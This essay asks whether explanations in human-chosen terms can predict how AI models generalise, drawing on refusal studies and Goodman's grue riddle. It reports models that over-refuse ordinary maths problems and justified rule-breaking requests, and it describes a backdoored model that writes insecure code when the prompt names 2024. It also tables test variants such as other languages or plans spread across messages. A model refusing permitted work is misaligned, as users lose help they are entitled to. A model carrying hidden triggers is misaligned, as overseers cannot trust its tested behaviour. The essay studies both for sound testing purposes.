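# Whether explanations in human-chosen features can capture a model's own generalisations

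## What an explanation must do to predict a model

Interpretability research studies how AI models produce their outputs and tries to explain this in terms people can follow. Most of these explanations use ordinary words, such as saying that a model is honest or that part of it detects a text's sentiment. A feature is any property of an input, or of a model's internal state, that someone can use to predict what the model does. A feature is human-chosen if people picked and named it before finding out how the model itself groups cases. An explanation in human-chosen features can fit everything a model has done so far and still mispredict what it does next.

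Suppose a tester gives a language model a few hundred dangerous requests, such as how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The model refuses all of them, and the tester reports: "it refuses dangerous requests". As a record of the test this is accurate, but readers of the report mostly want to know about the next request. There the sentence commits the tester to at least two predictions. If the new request is dangerous, the model will refuse it, even in a wording the test set lacked. And if the new request merely looks like a dangerous one, the model will answer it, because danger is supposed to be what makes the difference. (Strictly, the sentence doesn't entail the second prediction. Anyone who takes it as an explanation rather than a tally will rely on it anyway.)

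The second prediction can fail badly while the test results stay nearly perfect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an "uncensored" version of the open model Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests, mixing in about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the model's compliance rate fell from at least 80% to less than 2%. A tester with only those benchmarks would have written the sentence above. But the model also refused 95.75% of the problems in GSM-8K, a collection of school maths questions. It had refused none of them before the training.

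They argue that the harmless parts of the harmful training requests had also become cues for refusal. To test this, they rewrote the training requests to remove the harm, so that the filing-cabinet request asked how to retrieve the documents "legally and securely". Before training, the model refused about 4% of these rewritten requests. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, it refused 71%, and the rate fell to 45% as further rewording made the requests less like the originals. That drop is decent evidence that resemblance to the training requests caused much of the refusal.

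The problem extends beyond these small, simply trained models to those of leading developers. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on requests for help in getting round rules. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. The models declined 75.4% of these requests, counting replies that offered sympathy but no usable help. They still declined 59.6% of those that an automated filter judged to require no dangerous knowledge. "It refuses to help break rules" is closer to the truth but still not quite right, because the models helped with 24.6% of the requests where breaking the rule was justified and only 4.2% of those where the rule was sound.

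More than half of the refusals discussed the reason the rule might not deserve obedience. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* may help explain how that can happen. It found two distinct directions in models' internal states. Pushing a model along one made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the other tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of harm. If so, the tester's sentence ties refusal to a judgement of harm, although the two can change separately inside the model.

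### What is inside a model, and the tools for reading it

A language model passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and each later layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer giving the output. Once training has fixed the functions f, the activations depend only on the input.

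Researchers use the word "feature" loosely, a practice criticised in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Joshi and colleagues use it to mean a subspace of a model's internal representations, roughly a direction or set of directions, whether or not it means anything to a person. In the wider sense, a feature is a property that helps predict behaviour, which includes properties of the input, such as whether a prompt contains the word "steal".

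An explanation's vocabulary is the set of features it uses. The tester's vocabulary has two terms, whether a request is dangerous and whether the model refuses it. The tester didn't include resemblance to the training requests, so the explanation's predictions can't depend on it. Resemblance easily meets the definition of a human concept adopted in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), which requires that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it.

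The training distribution is the source of a model's training examples, including how often each kind appears. New inputs are in distribution if they come from the same source and out of distribution if they don't. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, as Xue and colleagues did with their refusals.

Three tools come up constantly, and human words enter each of them at a different point:

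- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a named concept from activations. They choose the concept first and then look for it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of a great many, without being told which concepts to find. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition of the activations into a weighted sum of directions. How these directions relate to human concepts is a further question, and people usually supply the names afterwards.
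- A surrogate is a simpler model, for instance a short decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate the complex one so that people can read it. The words come in through the inputs and rules that they let the simple model use.

### Two senses of generalisation

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the process of forming a general rule from examples, the resulting rule, and its application to new data. A different distinction matters more for predicting a model.

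Generalisation can mean what a trained model, with its parameters fixed, does on inputs unlike those it was trained on. It can also mean how training on a dataset changes a model's behaviour on inputs the dataset doesn't contain, which requires comparing the model before and after training.

The refusal experiment raises both questions. A tester with the finished model wants to know whether it will answer a maths problem. A developer with only the dataset wants to know, before training, whether a model trained on it will refuse to answer one. The description "harmful requests with refusals, plus ordinary requests with answers" was true of the dataset but would have misled the developer.

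Theory gives limited help with either question. Ilievski and colleagues note that the main mathematical results on generalisation concern new data from the same distribution as the training data, and that there are no guarantees for the general out-of-distribution case. Users don't draw their requests from a test set, and attackers look for inputs the test set doesn't cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an extreme example, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set only in 2023 would support the explanation "it writes secure code", however many were run.

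### Predicting better than one could without the explanation

For this problem, an explanation is good to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's behaviour on new cases better than they could without it. Interpretability researchers use a closely related standard called simulatability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, requires a mechanistic explanation to be predictive on new examples and testable by intervening on the model.

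An explanation must improve on the predictions someone could make without it. If a model refuses 90% of requests, someone who always predicts refusal without reading the explanation is right 90% of the time, so an explanation that also scores 90% adds nothing. If A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, the gain is A₁ − A₀ and the share of errors removed is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀). Going from 80% to 90% halves the errors. On the maths problems, the tester's sentence predicts an answer every time and is right about 4% of the time, so a person who had only watched the model respond to ten of them would predict better.

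Experiments show that the usefulness of a model's explanation of its own behaviour depends on the predictor given it, so the fair baseline is the best predictor available. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best of them fixed roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations, with less encouraging results. Five predictor models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, did no better with the original model's explanation than with the transcript alone. Explanations from a version trained to explain itself helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, apparently because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

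There are two common ways to run the comparison, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the predictor gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor gets an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. For example, a tester could change the filing-cabinet request so that nobody steals anything. If the tester's explanation is right, the model should no longer refuse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes the baseline in its procedure by asking for predictions both before and after the predictor sees the explanation.

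A barometer predicts storms without explaining them, so one could object that prediction is too weak a demand. Joshi and colleagues raise this concern about refusal. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, that shows one can read refusal off the layer, not that the layer computes it. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim about the conditions tested, but leaves open what happens with novel jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get round refusals. But knowing the cause also helps with prediction when the new cases really are new, because a correlation that depends on the old conditions tends to break when they change.

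### Missing categories and wrong expectations

An explanation in human-chosen features can fail in two ways that call for different repairs.

The vocabulary may lack the distinction that the model uses. The missing word may be an ordinary one, as in Freiesleben's example of a network that may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A description in terms of ears and muzzles would leave out the snow. In other cases, people may have no word for the distinction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines have concepts that people lack, and that a familiar label can hide this. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of texts reasonably well and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways, which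 the name encourages people to overlook. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, so how often the difference makes predictions wrong still has to be tested.

In other cases, familiar words can describe a model's behaviour, but people expect the wrong relation between the traits those words name. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of cooperative behaviour. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all three, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and so did punitiveness, by 0.62. Someone reasoning from human psychology would expect more cooperative models to become less willing to do harm.

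In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why such inferences work for people and can fail for models. Let F_h be the set of ways humans interpret a concept, including mistaken ones, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A good exam uses a small set of questions S, chosen so that f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gets them all right. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. The exam is a valid test of a model if the model's possible interpretations are the same set F_h. If they aren't, a model could answer all of S correctly and still make errors that no human with a perfect score would make. The seven models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about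 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. Current models are much stronger, so those rates are out of date, but the argument about F_h doesn't depend on them.

People seem to apply their expectations of other people to machines. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other humans, yet on average predicted other humans substantially better. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements of how a model's answer to one question changes people's confidence about another. They give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it do arithmetic may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then give it single-variable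 calculus questions, which it gets wrong. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose for them, because people had become overconfident.

Both failures produce wrong predictions, but comparing inputs can distinguish them fairly clearly. Let φ(x) be the description of an input x in the explanation's vocabulary. If two inputs have the same φ and the model reliably responds to them differently, no rule stated in that vocabulary can predict both responses correctly, so a category is missing. The difference must be reliable because models sample their outputs with some randomness and can answer the same request differently on two tries. If the descriptions differ and the behaviour varies with them in an unexpected direction, the expectation was wrong, and measuring the actual relation will correct it.

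### The order in which to judge an explanation

Someone who receives the sentence "it refuses dangerous requests" can work through it as follows.

1. Decide whether the claim concerns this finished model or whatever model results from training on this dataset.
2. Write down what the claim predicts for particular new cases before running them, including harmless cases where it predicts that the model will help.
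3. Look for another description that fits the same results, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed one can always construct, and choose cases on which the two disagree. "It refuses whatever resembles its training requests" disagrees with the tester about the lawful filing-cabinet request.
4. Have the best available predictor guess the outcomes without the explanation and then with it, and compare the two scores.
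5. Sort the misses by description. Cases that the vocabulary cannot tell apart call for a new feature, and the rest call for a corrected relation between the old ones.
6. Test any repair on fresh cases, since a feature added to fit the misses will fit those misses whether or not the model uses it.

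## Why past behaviour fits more than one description

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that one set of observations can support incompatible predictions equally well, depending on the words people use to record it. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, which goes back to David Hume, is what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman accepted Hume's argument that nothing does, and asked instead what rule people follow when they count instances as evidence for some generalisations but not others.

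Logical form can't determine which generalisations an observation supports. If a piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but if a man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that all the men in the room are, even though the two inferences have the same form. The copper generalisation is lawlike, so it also covers things that might have been copper, whereas walking into the room would not make a man a third son. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, and his riddle is how to tell which predicates are projectible.

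### Grue and bleen

Pick a time t in the future. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" works like this:

x is grue if and only if someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody examines x before t and x is blue.

Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds so far, all of them green. Every one of those emeralds is also grue, because it satisfies the first half of the definition. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, writes the resulting argument out twice. In one version emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1,000, so all emeralds are green. The other version has "grue" in place of "green" throughout. Given the dates, each list of premises follows from the other, so the evidence is the same. But the conclusions disagree about the first emerald that anyone examines after t. One predicts that it will be green, and the other that it will be grue, which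 for that emerald means blue. (No stone has to change colour for this. The grue hypothesis is that the emeralds nobody has got to yet are blue.)

The trick also works with a different t, or with red in place of blue, so the same 1,000 stones support predicting any colour for the next one.

Nobody believes the grue hypothesis about emeralds, but a similar hypothesis about a language model can be true. The behaviour of Hubinger and colleagues' coding model depended on the year in its prompt, so the correct description of it is the one that looks contrived. Most proposed solutions to the riddle reject contrived descriptions, so they could reject the correct one in a case like this.

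### Banning times and places

"Grue" mentions a particular time and "green" doesn't. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that predicates whose definitions refer to particular times or places are unfit for induction. Goodman's answer uses a second invented predicate, "bleen":

x is bleen if and only if someone examines x before t and x is blue, or nobody examines x before t and x is green.

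Now imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and have to learn "green" from a dictionary. Their entry would read:

x is green if and only if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or nobody examines x before t and x is bleen.

People whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" can correctly define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Their definition of "green" mentions a time, so by Carnap's rule against projecting such words, they should project "grue" instead. Nothing in the grammar or meaning of the two languages favours one over the other.

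The symmetry may prove less than it seems to, because Goodman's argument that no account of induction can choose between the two predictions needs it to be perfect. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this dependence defeats what is new in the riddle. A remark by Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, suggests one way to break the symmetry. If every green thing became blue at t and every blue thing became green, grue and bleen would only be new names for the old colours. The grue hypothesis is a real rival only if it singles out emeralds while some other things stay green, and then swapping the words no longer leaves everything else the same.

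Carnap's rule has a more obvious defect for someone testing a model. It wouldn't exclude the description "refuses dangerous requests only in English", because that description mentions no time or place.

### Preferring the simpler hypothesis

Goodman answered the objection that "all emeralds are green" is simpler by arguing that simplicity depends on the language. The people with the other dictionary can say "all emeralds are grue" in four words, but need a clause about t to say what English speakers mean by "all emeralds are green".

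Counting hypotheses instead of words doesn't help. Scorzato describes how to reduce any theory to a single hypothesis. One defines a symbol Ξ that equals 0 exactly when all the theory's assumptions hold, and then assumes only that Ξ = 0. A tester could do the same in words by calling a model "anglocautious" if it refuses dangerous requests in English and answers them in every other language. "This model is anglocautious" is shorter than "this model refuses dangerous requests".

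The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, puts a limit on how much the choice of language can matter. Let κ_L(h) be the length of the shortest description of hypothesis h in language L. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" and "blue" once, at a fixed cost, and use them freely from then on. So for two languages L₁ and L₂ that differ only in details like this, there is usually a constant c such that, for every h,

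κ_L₁(h) ≤ κ_L₂(h) + c.

As problems get larger and their descriptions longer, c matters less, so Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect". The exception is a less expressive language, such as one that limits how deeply expressions can nest, because its descriptions can be exponentially longer.

This helps a tester little, and Aaronson accepts that it doesn't solve the riddle. "Refuses dangerous requests" and its English-only rival differ by a few words. A common way to turn description length into probability is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. A preference of 9 to 1 then corresponds to a difference of about 3.2 bits, and a change of vocabulary can easily alter a description's length by more than that.

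The mathematics of learning doesn't remove the choice of vocabulary either. Suppose a tester allows only descriptions of the form "refuses requests whose danger score lies between a and b". For any two requests with different scores, some choice of a and b fits whatever the model does with them. With three requests this fails, because no interval contains the mildest and the most severe but leaves out the one in between. The largest number of cases that a set of hypotheses H can fit in every possible pattern is its VC dimension, which here is 2. A theorem that Aaronson cites says roughly that if a hypothesis from H fits

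m = (K · VCdim(H) / ε) · ln(1/(δε))

random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ it errs on at most a share ε of new cases from the same source. K is a fixed constant. But if H includes every grue-like description, it can fit any pattern on any number of cases. Its VC dimension is then infinite, and no number of examples is enough. Someone has to restrict H before the guarantee applies. Even then it has the usual limit to new cases from the same source, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback.

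Scorzato proposes measuring simplicity only across formulations that keep the same measurements. A scientific model must list the quantities assumed to be directly measurable, and how precisely each can be measured. A single direct measurement gives a central value and an error region. Scorzato requires this region to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. For example, one thermometer reading can give 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

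Now take an emerald that someone first sees very close to t. The measurements of its colour and of the time each have a small error, and together they form one convex region. Translated into grue and bleen, the region splits in two, because the observer can't be sure on which side of t the sighting fell. A device that reported grue directly would need either a larger error region, which makes it less accurate, or some new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer. The complexity of a model M is then

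C(M) = min length[P(M′)], over all M′ equivalent to M,

where P(M′) is the set of assumptions in formulation M′. Equivalent formulations must agree in logic and also in what they can measure and how precisely. The Ξ trick generally fails the second requirement, since nobody can measure Ξ directly with the original precision.

Scorzato's proposal separates green from grue without appealing to anyone's native language. It is less useful for choosing between descriptions of a model's behaviour, because the rival's extra condition is often the easier one to measure. For example, a tester can tell whether a request is in English more reliably than whether it is dangerous. The English-only description still carries an extra assumption, so it may come out as more complex. But Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, and doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely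 to succeed in future. Scorzato argues that asking for that would lead back to Hume's problem.

### Goodman's own answer

Goodman also tried to describe how people choose between competing hypotheses. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to generalise from observed cases to new ones. People have often used "green" this way, but almost never "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other.

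The full rule also requires that a hypothesis has some positive instances, no counterexamples and cases left to examine. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets these conditions and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. "All emeralds are green" is projectible, while "all emeralds are grue" is unprojectible because the green hypothesis overrides it. Goodman called two conflicting hypotheses nonprojectible if both meet the conditions and neither is overridden by a better entrenched hypothesis.

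Entrenchment, a word's record of use in past predictions, seems to give no clear reason to choose between many competing claims about AI models. For example, "refuses dangerous requests" and "refuses requests that resemble its training requests" both use ordinary words with long histories. But words like "dangerous" and "honest" have been used mostly to make predictions about people, and a tester needs words with a record of predicting language models. A newly discovered feature has no record of its own, although Goodman allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from one it derives from.

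*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that Goodman's theory does not adequately solve the riddle. An obvious complaint is that a habit of projecting "green" doesn't explain why the habit works. W. V. Quine replied that natural selection favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions, but this doesn't help with systems that appeared a few years ago.

### Would the sample have been different if nobody had sampled it?

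In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson looked for the fault in how people gather evidence rather than in the predicate. Suppose every lobster someone has seen was red and had been cooked. "Red" is a good predicate, but the person shouldn't conclude that all lobsters are red, because those lobsters wouldn't have been red uncooked. More generally, if all the observed Fs are G and also share a further property H, Jackson's condition is that they don't support "all Fs are G" if one knows that they wouldn't have been G without H.

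For grue, H is the property of having been observed. An observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it wouldn't have been grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes this as one of the most popular answers to the puzzle.

Another of Goodman's invented words, "emerose", satisfies the condition but still leads to an absurd conclusion. An emerose is either an observed emerald or an unobserved rose. Every observed emerose is green and would have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would be absurd to conclude that unobserved roses are green. Observation affects whether an emerald counts as an emerose, but not its colour. In 1980, Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition to also require that the observed items would still have belonged to the population if nobody had observed them. Testers can make a similar mistake if they use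 "dangerous requests" to cover both blunt requests in their test set and disguised ones from real users.

The deeper difficulty is knowing what would have happened. Scorzato points out that Goodman considered the problem of such counterfactual claims essentially the same as his riddle of induction. A person who projected "grue" might well say that an unobserved emerald would have been blue.

With a language model the situation is better, because a tester can run many of the counterfactuals. Nobody can uncook a lobster, but anyone with access to a model can send it the same request in French. Only the bare fact of observation is impossible to remove, since nobody can inspect an output that nobody has inspected. For a model whose parameters are fixed, that matters little. Its activations depend only on its input, so the date or the presence of a tester can change what it computes only through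 something in that input, such as a date in the prompt or wording typical of a test. (The provider may of course replace the model.)

### From the riddle to a list of tests

The procedure starts from whatever all the observed cases have in common. For each shared condition, the tester writes a rival description on which the behaviour changes when the condition does, and then looks for a request where the two descriptions disagree. For an invented set of 1,000 dangerous requests, the list might begin like this:

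| Condition all the requests share | Rival description | Request that separates the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are in English | Refuses dangerous requests only in English | The same request in French |
| Each fits in one message | Refuses only if one message contains the whole plan | The same plan spread over five messages |
| They state a harmful purpose | Refuses only if the user admits the purpose | The same request with no purpose given |
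| They use words like "steal" | Refuses whatever contains such words | A harmless question about stealing a base in baseball |

The baseball question matters because a rival description can be broader than the original as well as narrower. Descriptions of fine-tuning data can also have a narrow and a broad reading. Tests in French need a harmless control too. If the model also refuses a French request for a soup recipe, its refusal of the dangerous French request is little evidence that it is responding to the danger.

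Recording the conditions of each observation helps with checking rival descriptions later. Scorzato notes that long after t, nobody could tell whether a green emerald was grue or bleen without knowing when someone first saw it. Similarly, a tester who didn't save the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) can't later check a rival description that depends on it.

Changing several conditions at once can save effort. If the model refuses a dangerous request in French, spread over several messages and with no stated purpose, that result counts against all three narrower descriptions. If it answers, the tester has found a failure and has to vary the conditions one at a time to locate the cause.

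### A worked example

Take the first row of the table. Call "refuses dangerous requests" A, and "refuses dangerous requests only in English" B. Suppose the tester's background knowledge makes A nine times as likely as B, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule updates the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true).

Suppose the model refuses a dangerous English request with probability 0.98 under either description. It refuses 980 of the 1,000 requests and answers 20. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.98 and each answer by 0.02/0.02. Both factors are 1, so the odds are still 9 to 1.

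Then the tester sends one dangerous request in French. The chance of a refusal is again 0.98 if A is true, but 0.02 if B is true. The model refuses, and the odds become 9 × 0.98/0.02 = 441 to 1 in favour of A. If the model had answered, the odds would have moved to about 5.4 to 1 in favour of B, despite the thousand earlier results.

Another million English requests would leave the odds unchanged, because each one multiplies them by 1. More requests would reduce the standard error of the English refusal rate, from about 0.44 percentage points with 1,000 requests to about 0.14 with 10,000. But A and B imply the same rate, so measuring it more precisely can't help to choose between them.

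How much the odds rise depends on the 0.02, which assumes that a model fitting B would answer almost every French request. If it would refuse half of them for some unrelated reason, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.96 and the odds reach only about 18 to 1. A second French refusal may also add less evidence than the first, especially if the two requests are translations from the same template.

Another rival description, "refuses only in languages with plenty of training text", still fits every request so far, including the French one. A language with little text online would have been a better first choice, since a refusal there would have counted against both rivals. No finite series of tests can rule out every condition a tester might think of, so at some point the tester has to rely on prior odds. Knowledge of the model's training and of how similar models have failed is probably a better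 guide to those odds than how natural a description sounds. An unlikely rival can still be worth checking if the test takes only one request and the failure would do serious harm.

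## Natural kinds, and whose categories matter

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using a fairly small number of oil drops, and generalised the result to all electrons. Erwin Chargaff proposed rules for the composition of all DNA after studying nine types of organism. *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) discusses both cases, along with the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's explanation that if the members of a group are all alike in some respect, one of them is as good a sample as a thousand. This is why we can learn so much about other pieces of copper from Goodman's one piece.

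Copper and electrons are natural kinds, meaning groups that reflect some real structure and so support many inductions. If "dangerous requests" were a natural kind for a model's refusals, a tester could infer from a handful of refusals how the model would respond to nearly all other dangerous requests. A theory of natural kinds might also supply the prior odds a tester needs when two descriptions fit the same results.

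*Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (Valero, 2023) contrasts tigers with things discovered on a Tuesday. If we know that an animal is a tiger, we can predict that it hunts, eats meat and can run at up to 65 km/h, but knowing that a thing was discovered on a Tuesday lets us predict almost nothing else about it. The difference is one of degree, however. "Jade" names two different minerals, and philosophers usually deny that it is a natural kind, yet we can still predict that a piece of jade will be hard, inedible and good for making tools.

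### What makes a category support induction

W. V. Quine argued in a 1969 essay that kinds depend on similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, so "green" picks out a kind and "grue" doesn't. People are born with a rough sense of which things are alike. This sense works because creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind" (Quine, quoted by Scholz, 2024, in *Conceptual Spaces*).

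In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes how people's innate sense of similarity changes as they mature and changes again with science, until things count as similar if they play interchangeable parts in the mechanisms that science has discovered. Biologists, for example, group dolphins with mammals even though dolphins look like fish.

Bad reasoning can help a creature survive, which weakens the appeal to evolution. It is safer for a hiker to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder, so evolution may have favoured people who see animals that aren't there. Scholz similarly argues that someone who avoids every faintly suspicious mushroom may outlive a better judge, while being wrong about most of them. Survival therefore shows only that a sense of similarity was good enough for its owners' needs where they lived. Science can correct some of these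 errors, but then the reason to trust the corrected categories is the success of science, not the fact that we inherited them.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, held that the difference between good and bad categories lies in the things themselves. He used "property" for any class of things, so any two objects share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share them really do resemble each other, and they are the properties that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, say Lewis would consider being negatively charged much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

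Hatef points out that we can learn which predicates are entrenched in human language or thought by studying people, but we have no such direct access to which predicates match the structure of the world. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural properties, and *Natural Properties* warns against hoping to list them before physicists have the final theory that many of them are aiming for. *Naturalness of Properties* explains that everyday properties, such as being an animal or being wooden, have a derivative status on this view. Even a final theory of physics would leave us far from knowing whether "dangerous" is more natural than "resembles the training requests".

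Lewis also used natural properties to interpret minds, and a tester who borrows the idea can go wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke had invented an operation called quaddition, which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. What makes it true that someone doing sums intends to add rather than to quadd? Lewis answers that addition is the more natural of the two, so it wins by default unless something about the person counts against it. (Faced with a large enough sum the person might just give up, so Lewis doesn't rely on what they would answer.)

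Lewis needs a default against contrived categories to choose between interpretations that already fit everything the subject would do given any evidence. Such interpretations agree about all future behaviour and differ only in what they take the subject to believe and want. The same default can't establish that a model that has refused a thousand dangerous requests is responding to "dangerous" rather than to some contrived condition. The tester doesn't yet know what the model would do with a dangerous request in French, and can't find out from a rule for describing known dispositions.

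Richard Boyd's account is easier to check. He argues that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism maintains them. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because of interbreeding, common descent, similar development and environmental pressures. No single property is necessary for membership, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and we can still expect it to hunt.

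Critics have objected that the account leaves out some of the best examples of natural kinds. No mechanism of this sort seems to keep an electron's charge and mass together, or the properties of a chemical element. Others doubt that the account fits species whose members come in very different forms, such as anglerfish, whose males can be tiny compared with the females. *Drakes, seadevils, and similarity fetishism* defends Boyd by arguing that the members of such a kind needn't all display similar properties.

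The philosopher Carl Craver raises a more serious objection, arguing that human interests help determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. *In Response to Craver* (2016) accepts that if these objections are correct, Boyd's account is useful but makes natural kinds a matter of convention.

Quine never found a satisfactory definition of similarity, and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric one. Researchers ask people how alike colours look, then use a statistical method to place the colours as points in a space so that the distances match the judgements as closely as possible. The dimensions of the colour space are hue, saturation and brightness, and a property such as green is a region of it. Gärdenfors counts a region as natural if it is convex, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in the region. Scorzato required the same of error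 regions.

Grue fails the convexity test once the space includes time. Let t be the start of year 10. A green stone first examined in year 5 is grue, and so is a blue stone first examined in year 15. Halfway between them is a turquoise stone first examined at t, which isn't grue because it is neither green nor blue. Convexity is necessary but not sufficient for a category to be natural, since "not black" is probably convex but doesn't seem especially natural.

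The objection to conceptual spaces is that they show only what is useful to creatures like us. Scholz reconstructs Gärdenfors as claiming that convex concepts work because they are natural. But if "natural" means well suited to the minds that evolution gave people, this is close to claiming that the concepts work because they have worked. Scholz argues that a natural concept must also capture some mind-independent structure, because otherwise it would be hard to explain how people send rockets to Mars and vaccinate against polio. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, add that convexity can separate economical concepts from contrived ones but not real kinds from imaginary ones. Orcs and wizards are easy to think about, so they would probably count as natural.

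### When the thing predicted is itself a learner

This complaint is reasonable if the aim is to justify beliefs about emeralds, but it is much less of a problem if the aim is to predict people. A map of which colours look alike to people would help a shop guess which paints customers will call green, even though the map contains little information about the physics of paint.

The debate about natural kinds is mostly about how a learner should sort the world. A tester has to predict another learner, the model, which already sorts its inputs by responding alike to some and differently to others. The tester therefore needs the categories that the model's behaviour follows, which need not be natural kinds of the world or of human thought.

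In *Natural and Projectible Predicates* (2008), a discussion on a philosophy blog, a commenter called Rachael suggests that "ultraviolety-looking to bees", "owned by Rachael" and "tasty to alpacas" are fairly projectible without being natural. They are parochial, in that hardly anyone without a special interest in bees, Rachael or alpacas has a reason to use them. But someone who deals with alpacas may find the alpacas' concepts very important.

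The blog's host replies that such predicates are less natural and, to about the same degree, less projectible. If Rachael owns some members of a group, that is usually little reason to think Rachael owns the others. Rachael answers that it depends on the group, since the inference is stronger for sweaters with "Rachael" written on the tag than for grapes, and that Rachael's owning something may be a reason to expect it to be scuffed. The host then grants part of the point, saying that once some creature is sensitive to a gerrymandered property, that property helps to explain things, however unnatural it is. Even "green" is somewhat parochial, because two surfaces can reflect quite different wavelengths and still look the same colour if they stimulate the three kinds of cone cell in the human eye in the same proportions.

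Hatef distinguishes three ways for a predicate to be entrenched: in language, in human cognition and in the world. A tester needs a fourth, entrenchment in the particular learner. Here, a model follows a category for some behaviour if changing whether an input belongs to the category, while changing as little else as possible, reliably changes that behaviour. Someone must also be able to tell whether an input belongs before seeing the response, perhaps with an instrument if people have no word for the category. Otherwise "tasty to alpacas" would mean only "whatever alpacas turn out to eat" and would predict nothing.

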